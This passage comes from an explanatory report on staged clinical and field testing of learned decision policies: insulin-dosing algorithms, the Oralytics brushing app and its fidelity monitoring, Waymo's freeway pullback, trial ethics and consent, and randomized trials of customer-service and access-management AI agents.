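That system is called iNCDSS. The report of its randomized trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, cites Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, for a description of the algorithm. The two systems are easy to confuse because they came from the same hospital and some of the same researchers.

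| | RL-DITR | iNCDSS |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Reinforcement learning on simulated patients, plus imitation of doctors | XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, trained on past insulin doses |
| Patients in the training records | 12,981 | 3,275 |
| Patients in the first trial, without a control group | 16 | 23 |
| Dates of that trial or the next | June to October 2022 | Randomized trial, October 2021 to September 2022 |

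The randomized trial of iNCDSS began eight months before RL-DITR's first trial, which rules out a simple progression from one system to the other. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study to Assess the Efficacy and Safety of iNCDSS*, a copy of the trial registration, Zhongshan Hospital had set up iNCDSS in 2019, and the investigators justified the randomized trial by citing an earlier one at a single center. In that earlier trial, Chen and colleagues report, physicians accepted 97.8 percent of the recommended doses, and median daily blood sugar fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. Success with one computational method is not evidence for another, and an October 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different methods in this field.

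The randomized trial of iNCDSS, introduced in the discussion of noninferiority margins, included 149 patients at three hospitals. After each patient had a day of ordinary insulin treatment, investigators randomly assigned them to five days of dosing by iNCDSS or by senior endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience. Time in range was 76.4 percent with iNCDSS and 73.6 percent with the endocrinologists, which met the 6-point margin. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

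Physicians reviewed every iNCDSS recommendation, as they had with RL-DITR, but they adopted 752 of 760. The eight rejections involved at most eight of the 75 patients, so physicians accepted every recommendation for at least 67 patients. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* therefore comes close to measuring the value of the algorithm itself, and overrides can't have hidden much of a difference between the groups.

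The trial was too small because the investigators had planned for a standard deviation of 12 points in time in range, and the actual figure was about 17. If the algorithm and the endocrinologists had been exactly equal, a trial of this size would have met the margin only about 58 percent of the time. Failing to meet it would therefore have been only weak evidence that the algorithm was worse, though the small size doesn't invalidate the result.

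Such a system could help most on wards without a diabetes specialist, where patients are often sicker and eat less regularly. The trial took place on endocrinology wards and excluded patients with severe infections or planned surgery, so its result may not carry over. Zhongshan Hospital has since begun another randomized trial on general wards. Tundra Space's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, a copy of the registration last updated in August 2025, lists a target of 140 patients and a planned completion date of May 2026. The summary doesn't name the algorithm, so it is unclear which system the trial is testing.

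### Oralytics, an algorithm that kept learning

Both insulin systems learned from past records before their trials began. The algorithm in Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well, kept learning from participants during the trial. An electric toothbrush recorded how each person brushed. Twice a day for 70 days, about an hour before the person's usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt.

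Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*, explain how it works:

1. Each morning, the algorithm collects the latest information on each participant: how well they have brushed over the past week, how many prompts they have received and whether they opened the app the day before.
2. It estimates how much a prompt would improve the next brushing session, and how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate includes a penalty for prompting people so often that they stop paying attention.
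3. It converts the estimate into a probability and sends a prompt with that probability.
4. Every Sunday, it updates its estimates using data from everyone in the trial so far.

This is a form of Thompson sampling. The conversion in the third step uses the function

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / [1 + c × exp(−bx)]ᵏ

where x is the predicted advantage of sending a prompt, and b, c and k are constants that set the shape of the curve. The algorithm averages ρ over the plausible values of x. If it is nearly certain that a prompt would help, the probability approaches 80 percent. If it is nearly certain that a prompt would be useless or worse, the probability approaches 20 percent.

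These limits preserve positivity, so analysts can still estimate the effect of a prompt at moments when the algorithm strongly favored one option. They also keep the weight on any single decision from exceeding 5. However, when the algorithm predicts that a prompt won't help, participants still receive one at least a fifth of the time. An unnecessary reminder to brush does little harm, but an insulin trial could use such limits only where both doses were medically acceptable.

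The researchers set the learning method before the trial. They registered the study in November 2022 (*Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, 2022) and tried a first version on 10 people in the spring of 2023. They also used simulated participants, based on data from earlier studies, to test design choices such as whether the algorithm should learn separately for each person or pool everyone's data. Pooling gave better average brushing in every version of the simulation, so they used it in the main trial, which enrolled 79 people between September 2023 and July 2024.

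After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a new simulator from the participants' data and again compared pooling with separate learning. Pooling produced 69.7 seconds of good brushing per session and separate learning produced 69.4. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds matters very little, and the simulated participants who brushed least did about equally well with either approach.

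They also used the new simulator to check whether the algorithm had really learned anything, since an algorithm that keeps updating can appear to find a pattern that is only chance. For each of 16 situations, they simulated 500 trials in which a prompt had no effect in that situation, then compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial. The real estimates differed clearly from the simulated ones on evenings when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. In that situation, the algorithm had learned that prompts help. It had also learned that they don't help in the morning for someone who already brushes well and has had several prompts. A third apparent discovery, about mornings after poor brushing, was probably chance, because it looked just like the results of the simulated trials.

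This is good evidence that the algorithm could learn from a small trial. It doesn't show that people brush better with Oralytics than without it, because every participant used the app. Trella and colleagues left the trial's main analysis of whether prompts improved brushing for a separate publication.

### Monitoring the algorithm while it runs

An algorithm that updates itself every week can go wrong in ways that nobody checked for before the trial. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, use the term algorithm fidelity for its responsibility to protect participants and keep the data scientifically useful. For Oralytics, they wrote software that checked for problems automatically and sorted them into three levels:

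- **Red** problems threaten participants or the data, for example if someone gets far too many prompts or the database fails to save. The software emails the engineers immediately.
- **Yellow** problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalizing. The engineers also get an email but have more time to respond.
- **Green** problems need only a written record, so that analysts can allow for them later.

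The researchers also prepared fallback methods, backup procedures that start automatically when something fails. The most useful one relied on the algorithm's unusual practice of sending every phone a complete schedule for the next 70 days each morning, instead of a single day's decisions. If the server failed, the phone continued with the last schedule it had received.

| Problem | Fallback | Incidents | Participants affected, added over incidents |
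|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down | Follow the last schedule on the phone | 4 | 94 |
| The algorithm couldn't read its database | Decide each prompt by a coin toss | 3 | 7 |
| Data from the app were missing or unreadable | Leave those data out of the weekly update | 8 | 8 |

All 15 incidents were yellow. Without the fallbacks, engineers would have had to improvise changes to the algorithm during a registered trial, and it would have been unclear what treatment the trial had tested.

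The monitoring had gaps, however. An error in saving data made the records of seven of the 79 participants (9 percent) unusable. Trella and colleagues don't include it among the 15 incidents and report no red problems, so the checks either missed it or didn't cover the software responsible. In another case, the program that passes schedules to the phones timed out waiting for the algorithm and sent some participants a blank schedule. Clinic staff noticed on their dashboard that few participants had prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault the next business day. The researchers classed this as green because the algorithm was working. But those participants received no prompts, which is the kind of failure the red level is for. It would be better to grade a fault by its effect on participants than by which software caused it.

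### The next Oralytics trial

A randomized trial registered as NCT07167875 will test the Oralytics coaching. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists a planned enrollment of 230 adults from dental clinics in California. After two weeks of practice with the toothbrush, half will receive ordinary brushing instructions for 19 weeks, and the other half will receive the same instructions plus Oralytics. The main outcome is the change in how closely people follow the recommendation to brush for two minutes twice a day.

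Trella and colleagues had expected this phase to start in spring 2025. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the registration last updated in December 2025, lists the trial as enrolling by invitation, with a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027. The trial should therefore still be under way, with results due in late 2027 at the earliest.

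By the formula for two equal groups, a trial of 230 people has 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, before allowing for dropout. The trial can show whether the whole package of prompts, feedback, lessons and small rewards improves brushing, but not whether the learning algorithm contributes anything, because no group will get the same package with prompts sent at random or on a fixed schedule.

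Pooling also complicates the analysis. When the algorithm learns from one participant's brushing, it changes the prompts that others receive, so people in the coaching group aren't fully independent. A run of unusual participants early on could affect everyone who joins later. Analysts who ignore this dependence may report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### Waymo's retreat from freeways

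Developers may also have to scale back a policy's use after it has been widely deployed. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that California had barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year.

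A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo had stopped only the kind of driving in which the problem had appeared, which is possible only if an operator can restrict that driving separately. Carscoops (November 2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of them without a fix.

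Waymo's main evidence of safety is its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo cars or human drivers, so the comparison depends on how well the company matched the two. Human drivers may have driven older cars, on different roads or in worse weather, and may have been more or less likely to report a minor injury. But to explain the whole difference, such factors would have to raise the human drivers' recorded injury-crash rate more than fivefold, so Waymo probably has some real safety advantage, even if it is smaller than 82 percent.

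The average isn't enough to decide whether the cars should be on freeways. A car that drives into a closed construction zone without hitting anybody adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, however dangerous the mistake. The analysis also ended more than four months before California acted. Even 270 million miles is not much data on the rarest and worst outcomes. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average fewer than three over that distance, and would have none about 7 percent of the time.

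### What triggered each change

| Change in exposure | What prompted it | Was the rule fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR: from past cases to 16 patients | Good ratings from specialists and use by physicians at the bedside | The researchers describe the steps but give no pass mark |
| iNCDSS: from 23 patients to a randomized trial | Lower blood sugar in a trial without a control group | No pass mark given for starting the trial, but a fixed margin for judging it |
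| Oralytics: switching to a backup schedule | A software fault | Yes, and the switch was automatic |
| Oralytics: from 79 people to a randomized trial of 230 | Completion of the first phase, which informed a redesign | The second phase was planned, with no required result given |
| Waymo: leaving freeways | Several incidents, then an order from California | Apparently not; officials responded to particular events |

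In these cases, people used fixed rules for small, reversible changes and their own judgment for most of the large ones. Judgment is often reasonable for scaling back a deployment, because a list of stopping conditions can't anticipate every failure. Few people would think to include a car that tries to drive around the police, and a regulator who had to wait for a predefined threshold would have acted too late.

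Relying on judgment is harder to defend when the decision is whether to expose more people to a policy, because those deciding have usually spent years on the system and can find something encouraging in almost any result. The endocrinologists who first reviewed RL-DITR at the bedside found about 30 percent of its plans unacceptable, and the trial in 16 patients began the following month. Starting it may have been right, since physicians could still reject any dose. But no pass mark had been set, so nobody can say what result would have delayed the trial.

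Waymo and the regulator could agree now on what the cars must do before they return to freeways, such as handling 300 varied construction closures on a test track without entering any of them. By the rule of three, that result would put the failure rate in similar closures below 1 percent, with about 95 percent confidence. The company and the regulator could decide whether 1 percent is low enough before they see the results.

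## What are people exposed in the early stages owed?

The first people a new policy treats take a risk that later users avoid, because the early results reveal the policy's faults. Medical ethics has a long-standing test of when it is fair to assign someone's treatment at random. The test was designed for comparing one drug with another, and it needs some adapting to fit a learned policy.

### Whose uncertainty counts?

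Doctors have a duty to give each patient the best treatment they know of. A randomized trial is compatible with that duty only under equipoise, when nobody knows which treatment is best. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that the usual understanding of this rule made trials almost impossible. If the investigator must consider the evidence for two treatments exactly balanced, a hunch or the first pair of results is enough to upset that balance. Most investigators start a trial because they suspect the new treatment is better.

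Freedman instead proposed clinical equipoise, which exists when expert clinicians disagree, or soon will, about which treatment is better. The trial must also have a reasonable chance of settling the disagreement. An investigator may strongly prefer one treatment and still run the trial, as long as colleagues they consider competent prefer the other. If no experts support a treatment, as with the quack cancer remedy Laetrile, testing it on patients is unethical.

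In 2019, the favorable estimate by the AI Clinician's developers would not have made it wrong to assign patients to ordinary care, because one team's reading of disputed records is not a professional consensus. But neither side in that dispute preferred the system to ordinary care, so assigning patients to the system in a large trial that let it control treatment would have failed Freedman's test.

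The relevant experts also have to come from more than one profession. An intensive-care doctor may not notice that an impressive estimate depends on a few dozen trajectories, and a statistician may not notice that a recommended dose is dangerous.

Experts can also be unsure about a policy's average results while agreeing that some of its actions are wrong. Uncertainty about the AI Clinician as a whole, for example, would not have justified following its hazardous recommendations. Investigators should block such actions before the trial begins, and the trial then tests the restricted policy.

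### Does equipoise have to hold again at each stage?

Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, argues that each stage of a trial needs its own uncertainty. His example is a cancer trial that first tests two doses of a drug, then compares the better one with standard care. At the start, experts disagree about whether the drug deserves further development, but almost nobody thinks it is ready for routine use. If a dose passes a threshold set in advance, some experts now expect the drug to beat standard care and others doubt it, so clinical equipoise exists for the first time.

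This fits staged trials of policies well. Experts might disagree about whether an insulin algorithm is good enough to advise doctors but agree that it shouldn't yet act alone. Their disagreement would justify only a trial in which the algorithm advises doctors.

Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, are less confident that equipoise is enough. They ask who checks that experts are still uncertain when a trial keeps changing, and against which comparison group. They would keep equipoise for conventional late-stage trials and add other tests where its status is unclear. One is "randomisation risk", the risk of being assigned to a group that people already suspect is worse. Investigators should keep that risk within acceptable limits and tell participants about it. When a policy looks promising, the people assigned to usual care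 may be the ones who bear this risk.

The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Kimmelman's approach works if somebody has written down what each stage is meant to settle; otherwise, an ethics committee will need the extra tests.

In a SMART, experts have to be uncertain which second-stage option is better for the people who actually reach that stage. In the smoking trial, none of the 41 people who switched from varenicline to nicotine replacement had quit, so it would be hard to justify offering that switch in a new trial. A patient's health can also change between randomizations and rule out an option that was reasonable at enrollment.

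One solution is to let patients refuse options they find unacceptable. STAR*D, a large US depression trial, let patients whose first drug had failed choose whether to switch treatments or add a second one. According to MDedge, those who had done better on the first drug preferred to add a treatment, so the two groups differed from the start and the trial couldn't compare switching with adding. Most patients would probably accept that loss, though a real one, in exchange for having a say.

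### Consenting to actions that nobody can list

A consent form for a drug trial can name the drug. A form for a learned policy can't list its future actions, because they depend on measurements that don't exist yet. It can describe the limits within which the policy will act. For an insulin algorithm, patients should learn:

- the largest dose it can give, and whether a doctor approves each dose
- whether developers may change the algorithm during the trial
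- how many people have used it so far, and what their results can't rule out
- how to leave, and who takes over their treatment when they do.

For the third item, a form that reports no serious harm in 16 patients should also state that this result can't rule out a serious harm rate of 17 percent. The last item matters more for a policy than for a single treatment, because the next doctor has to deal with whatever the algorithm did an hour ago.

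Investigators also have to decide how often to ask for consent. In *Feasibility of the "LvL UP" trial*, a pilot SMART of health coaching in Singapore, participants gave written consent before joining. After four weeks, the investigators re-randomized people who had made little use of the coaching or had not found it useful. Asking for consent once seems adequate for low-risk coaching.

Elizabeth Krakow, who designed a SMART for acute myeloid leukemia, concluded that asking for consent only once, at the start, was not adequate in that trial. Relias Media's *Unique Informed Consent Challenges of Sequentially Randomized Trials* reports her concern that patients would struggle to remember a conversation from weeks earlier and that much of a long form would be irrelevant to the choice in front of them. More seriously, nobody could know the risks at the outset, because a patient who looked fit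 for a stem cell transplant might later develop kidney trouble. Krakow decided that doctors had to hold a new consent discussion before each randomization.

Asking for consent repeatedly can bias a trial's results, because the people who decline at the second stage are unlikely to be typical of those who reach it. An app that makes 210 decisions per person also cannot ask before each one. A workable rule is to ask once for frequent, minor decisions and again before randomizing any serious one. Kimmelman would also ask again when a trial crosses a threshold, even though this slows the trial. For a policy, that means asking before it gains autonomy or starts to take more dangerous actions.

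Being honest about uncertainty may discourage some people from taking part. In *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research*, a survey experiment using invented studies, patients were less willing to participate when the description said that experts were uncertain. Freedman would also have investigators disclose any strong preference of their own and say that other experts don't share it.

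### Committees and regulators

Before a trial begins, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, judges whether the risks are reasonable and the consent form is honest. It also reviews later changes to the protocol. An independent data monitoring committee sees the results as they accumulate, usually while the investigators can't, and recommends whether the trial should continue.

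Freedman pointed out that a monitoring committee can't solve the problem with the strict version of equipoise. If a doctor has a duty to act on the slightest evidence, agreeing not to look at it is like refusing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results. Under clinical equipoise, the committee has a better-defined job, which is to recommend stopping when its members believe that no open-minded clinician who saw the results would still favor the losing treatment.

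In a staged trial, the monitoring committee should also decide whether the policy has passed each gate. RL-DITR had no stated pass mark, so an outside committee would at least have had to ask for one. Besides the usual doctors and statisticians, the committee will need a member who understands the software.

Neither committee can review every update to an algorithm that learns weekly, as the one in Oralytics did. An ethics committee can approve the learning method and the limits on the algorithm's actions, then require a full review if developers want to change either. Heynemann and colleagues warn that committees may handle new trial arms as routine amendments and give them only an abbreviated review. Committees could treat a new version of a policy the same way.

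The main international guideline on adaptive trials, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, is still a draft. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards, endorsed the draft on June 25, 2025. According to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*, it covers confirmatory trials with changes planned in advance and based on accumulating data, and European consultation ran until November 30, 2025. The European Medicines Agency published the responses in *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*. They include requests for more examples and for explicit recognition of platform trials. The ICH working group considers such comments before it settles a final text, and until ICH adopts one, the draft is only a guide to regulators' thinking.

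The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on adaptive trials of drugs and biological products. According to *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, it sets out principles for designing, running and reporting these trials, and the information sponsors should submit. Separate FDA guidance from 2016 covers medical devices, which include most software for setting doses.

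In these documents, "adaptive" describes the trial, unlike in Murphy's title. A SMART with fixed probabilities therefore isn't adaptive, but a trial is adaptive if investigators plan to use interim results to drop a policy, change the sample size or shift assignment probabilities.

### Experiments outside the research rules

Companies constantly run randomized experiments, known as A/B tests, on their users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to these tests and rarely tell them. The risk is usually minimal, since most tests compare messages or layouts.

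In the United States, most of this testing is outside the federal rules on human research. The main set, the Common Rule, applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines research as systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge. The FDA has further rules for clinical studies of drugs and devices, which apply even when a company pays for its own trial of, say, an insulin-dosing device. A retailer that tests two refund policies with its own money is normally covered by neither set of rules. A hospital that compares two reminders for its own staff may also be exempt, because such work often counts as quality improvement, as *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) points out.

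Whether the legal rules apply therefore depends on funding, purpose and product, and only loosely on how much harm a policy could do. A company they don't cover can still tell users that it runs experiments, let them opt out, and have someone outside the product team review any test that could harm people's finances or health.

### Do people object to experiments themselves?

The public sometimes reacts badly to tests that look harmless. The education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to versions of its software with or without encouraging messages, and critics condemned the experiment. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so Pearson could easily have made its product worse by giving everyone the messages without testing them.

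Meyer and colleagues studied this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about someone who introduced policy A for everyone, introduced policy B for everyone, or ran an experiment to compare them. In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Participants rated the appropriateness of each decision on a five-point scale, giving 3.93 to printing the checklist on badges, 4.35 to putting it on posters, and 2.74 to randomly assigning patients to one or the other. The table shows the share who called each decision inappropriate in seven other scenarios.

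| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Driverless car design | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) gave a simpler explanation. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 60 percent will object to an experiment that serves one or the other at random, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The table is consistent with this. In six of the seven scenarios, the combined objections to A and B exceed the objections to the experiment, and in the seventh they fall short by 0.3 points. Dietvorst and colleagues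 also matched ratings to estimate how each person would rate the policy they liked less. The average was 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiment.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, all except the one about driverless cars, participants on average rated the experiment lower than whichever policy they personally liked less, which the dessert example can't explain. About 24 percent of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37 percent ranked the experiment as the best option.

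Later studies also disagree. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent rated the experiment below both policies. The researchers found no clear aversion to trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because respondents didn't think doctors already knew the answer. Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original effect with the original materials but not consistently in six altered versions, and concluded that it doesn't generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the new versions changed too many things at once to show why the effect weakened.

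The most useful result for investigators comes from a real decision. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about a program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent said an experiment was the most moral way to choose between two methods of encouraging people to take part. In a separate group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose the experiment. This second group could also earn money by predicting the results, which may have made information more attractive, and the stakes were much lower for a refrigerator voucher than for an insulin dose.

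Some of the objections deserve an answer regardless of how many people raise them. In the studies where Meyer and colleagues coded participants' comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy applied to everyone. People have no more say in an untested rollout than in an experiment, so the complaint is a good reason to give notice in both cases.

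### Early risk and people who never enrolled

Investigators usually recruit whoever is easiest to reach, which can be unfair in two ways. Patients at a poor clinic may take the early risks of a system that only rich hospitals will buy. Or investigators may exclude the sickest patients from every stage, so that the system is first tested on them after approval, without the trial's monitoring. The trial of iNCDSS, for example, left out people with severe infections. It is fairer to recruit early participants from the population that will use the policy, add high-risk groups once there is some evidence of safety, and guarantee care for anyone the trial injures.

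A policy can also affect people outside the trial, such as pedestrians who share the road with driverless cars or patients who share nurses with those in the trial. These people can't practically give consent, but there are precedents for proceeding without it. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* describes a 1920s experiment in Chicago that sent voting information to randomly chosen districts without asking residents. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* explains that a medical trial of whole groups may go ahead without individual consent if an ethics committee finds that the conditions for a waiver are met. Vogt and colleagues say that US committees customarily grant a waiver when a trial is low-risk and would be impracticable without one.

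A leaflet about voting easily passes that test, but it isn't clear that a two-ton car does, so consent can't be the main protection for bystanders. Investigators should count harms to bystanders as trial outcomes, include those harms in any limit on total harm, and give someone who represents bystanders a say in whether exposure increases. Otherwise, a sepsis policy could pass a trial that records only participants' results, even if it helps them by taking nurses away from other patients.

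### The cost of waiting

While a trial runs, people outside it go without a policy that may be better. Suppose a policy has probability p of improving care and otherwise makes it worse by the same amount. Users could adopt it now and keep it for T years, or wait d years for a trial that reliably gives the right answer. Ignoring effects on the trial's own participants, waiting does more good if

T > d × p / (1 − p)

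With a one-year trial and a 60 percent chance that the policy is better, waiting is worthwhile if people would use the policy for more than 18 months. At 90 percent, the threshold rises to nine years, or 1.8 years if a bad policy would do five times as much harm as a good one would do good. The calculation assumes that, without a trial, nobody would ever discover that the policy was harmful.

The case for testing slowly begins with the people exposed first, who can die from an error that a later version corrects. The benefit to later patients doesn't make up for their loss. Rare harms take tens of thousands of people to detect. A hospital that has reorganized its staff around an algorithm will also find it hard to give up, so a mistaken approval may last for years. The reply is that current care injures people too. Time alone also doesn't make a policy safer, and a year spent waiting for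 paperwork between two stages delays the policy without producing any evidence.

Those who want faster testing can argue that organizations already impose untested policies on everyone. Meyer (2019) argues in a set of lecture slides, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, that health systems often have an ethical obligation to experiment to learn what their own policies do. If randomized trials face heavy review and untested rollouts face none, managers will choose the rollout. This is a strong argument for making low-risk trials easy to start, but a much weaker one for skipping stages when a policy controls drugs or vehicles, because the realistic alternative there is usually to keep current practice rather than to switch everyone at once.

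Investigators can remove much of the delay without weakening the checks between stages. They can get approval for several stages together, book the monitoring committee before the results are due, and start recruiting for the next stage while the last patients finish the current one, as long as nobody enters the next stage until the policy has passed.

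## What changes when the policy is an AI agent?

An AI agent that answers customers or manages someone's inbox is a sequential decision policy, so investigators can test it with the same trial designs they use for an insulin algorithm. Companies have already run randomized trials of such agents. But developers may replace the model behind an agent during a trial, users change how they work with it, and some people will try to cheat it.

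### Alibaba's trial of a customer-service agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to work without it. The agent handled only standardized problems, which made up 5.8 percent of chats, and its supervisors handled all other chats themselves. They could take over from the agent at any time, and monitoring software called them in when the agent couldn't solve a problem or a customer seemed frustrated. The trial lasted 17 days. The full data set of 680,676 chats also includes a baseline from the two weeks before the trial.

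The table shows the agent's effects, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Chats | Length | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Customers back with the same problem within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the agent | −15.5% | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +2.3 points (−0.6 to 5.2) |
| All others | −1.8% | +0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | +0.2 points (−0.6 to 1.0) |
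| Total | −3.1% | +0.06 (−0.01 to 0.12) | +0.3 points (−0.5 to 1.1) |

The paper gives the first reduction in length as 16.8 percent because it reads a change in a logarithm as a percentage.

Customers got faster service from the agent but liked it less. Ratings for the other chats rose, apparently because supervisors had more attention to spare, since they switched away from those chats less often. Alibaba could detect this benefit because it randomized workers. If it had randomized chats, every worker would have had some help from the agent, and there would have been no workers without it for comparison.

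For chats suitable for the agent, the interval for the effect on repeat contacts includes an increase of five returning customers per 100. The increase in repeat contacts was statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, though they describe the effect as limited. With a noninferiority margin of 3 points, the trial would not have shown that the agent solved problems as well as people did.

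Humans took over more than 65 percent of the 11,069 chats that the agent started. Takeovers weren't random, so the researchers compared these chats with similar ones from the control group. Ratings held up when humans took over a problem the agent couldn't solve. They were 0.93 points lower when humans took over after the software detected frustration, but this probably exaggerates the harm, because the software picked out unhappy customers and the comparison chats included many contented ones. Ratings were also 0.86 points lower in chats the agent finished alone, even though those should have been the easy cases. These chats account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings, so better supervision alone probably wouldn't remove it.

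Alibaba began releasing the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended. The paper, like the one on RL-DITR, mentions no pass mark. The trial didn't test the agent without supervisors or on a wider range of problems. It was also too short to show whether dissatisfied customers later shopped elsewhere, and releasing the agent to everyone ended the comparison that could have shown this.

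### Microsoft's trial of an access-management agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes a test of a Microsoft agent that helps administrators write rules for who can sign in to a company's systems and under what conditions. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, recruited 162 freelance administrators and randomly chose 79 to see the agent's suggestions. Everyone did the same four tasks in a simulated company.

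The average total score was 2.66 out of 4 with the agent and 1.80 without it, a 48 percent improvement. Administrators with the agent also needed an estimated 43 percent less time to reach the same accuracy. The largest gain was in spotting missing security rules, where the score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1, which is still poor for a task that a company's security depends on.

The participants answered questions about the simulated company and couldn't change its rules, so the trial tested the agent only as an adviser. The agent can also draft rules by itself for an administrator to approve, but the trial didn't test this. The trial had no group that accepted the agent's suggestions unchanged, so the results can't show how much the administrators contributed. Bono and colleagues add that they didn't measure long-term learning or overreliance on the agent.

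### Staged access without a control group

OpenAI expanded access to its Dots agents in stages without reporting any randomization. Dots are personal assistants that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that Dots launched on September 29, 2026, for subscribers to the Pro plan and a premium business plan. OpenAI built them to ask permission before sensitive actions, such as permanently deleting data. Pro starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI tested Dots in November with selected subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, then opened them to all Plus subscribers on December 2.

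Staged access limits how many people a fault can hurt, and requiring approval for purchases limits the damage to each of them. But results from one group of users are weak evidence about the next. In Forlini (2026), *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, OpenAI describes Pro subscribers as "the power user audience". They probably write clearer instructions and notice more mistakes than the average Plus subscriber. Without a comparison group of similar users who lacked Dots, OpenAI could count complaints and completed tasks but couldn't measure whether Dots made users better off.

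Users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. Newer tools may well save time, but programmers could still misjudge how much.

OpenAI could easily have run a randomized comparison. In November, it could have invited a random half of the Plus subscribers who wanted to try Dots and compared them with the other half, who would have waited until December, as they did anyway.

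### When the agent changes during the trial

Dots also changed between September and December. In November, according to Forlini, OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models than GPT-6 Astra, its top model at the time. It then released the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol about two weeks before the wider release. Much of what OpenAI learned from Pro subscribers in October therefore concerned a different policy from the one Plus subscribers received.

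Updating an agent during a trial breaks the consistency condition, because one label then covers two different treatments. Suppose an agent raises task success by 6 points in the first half of a trial, and an updated version lowers it by 2 points in the second half. The average gain will be 2 points, and investigators may recommend the updated version even though it does harm.

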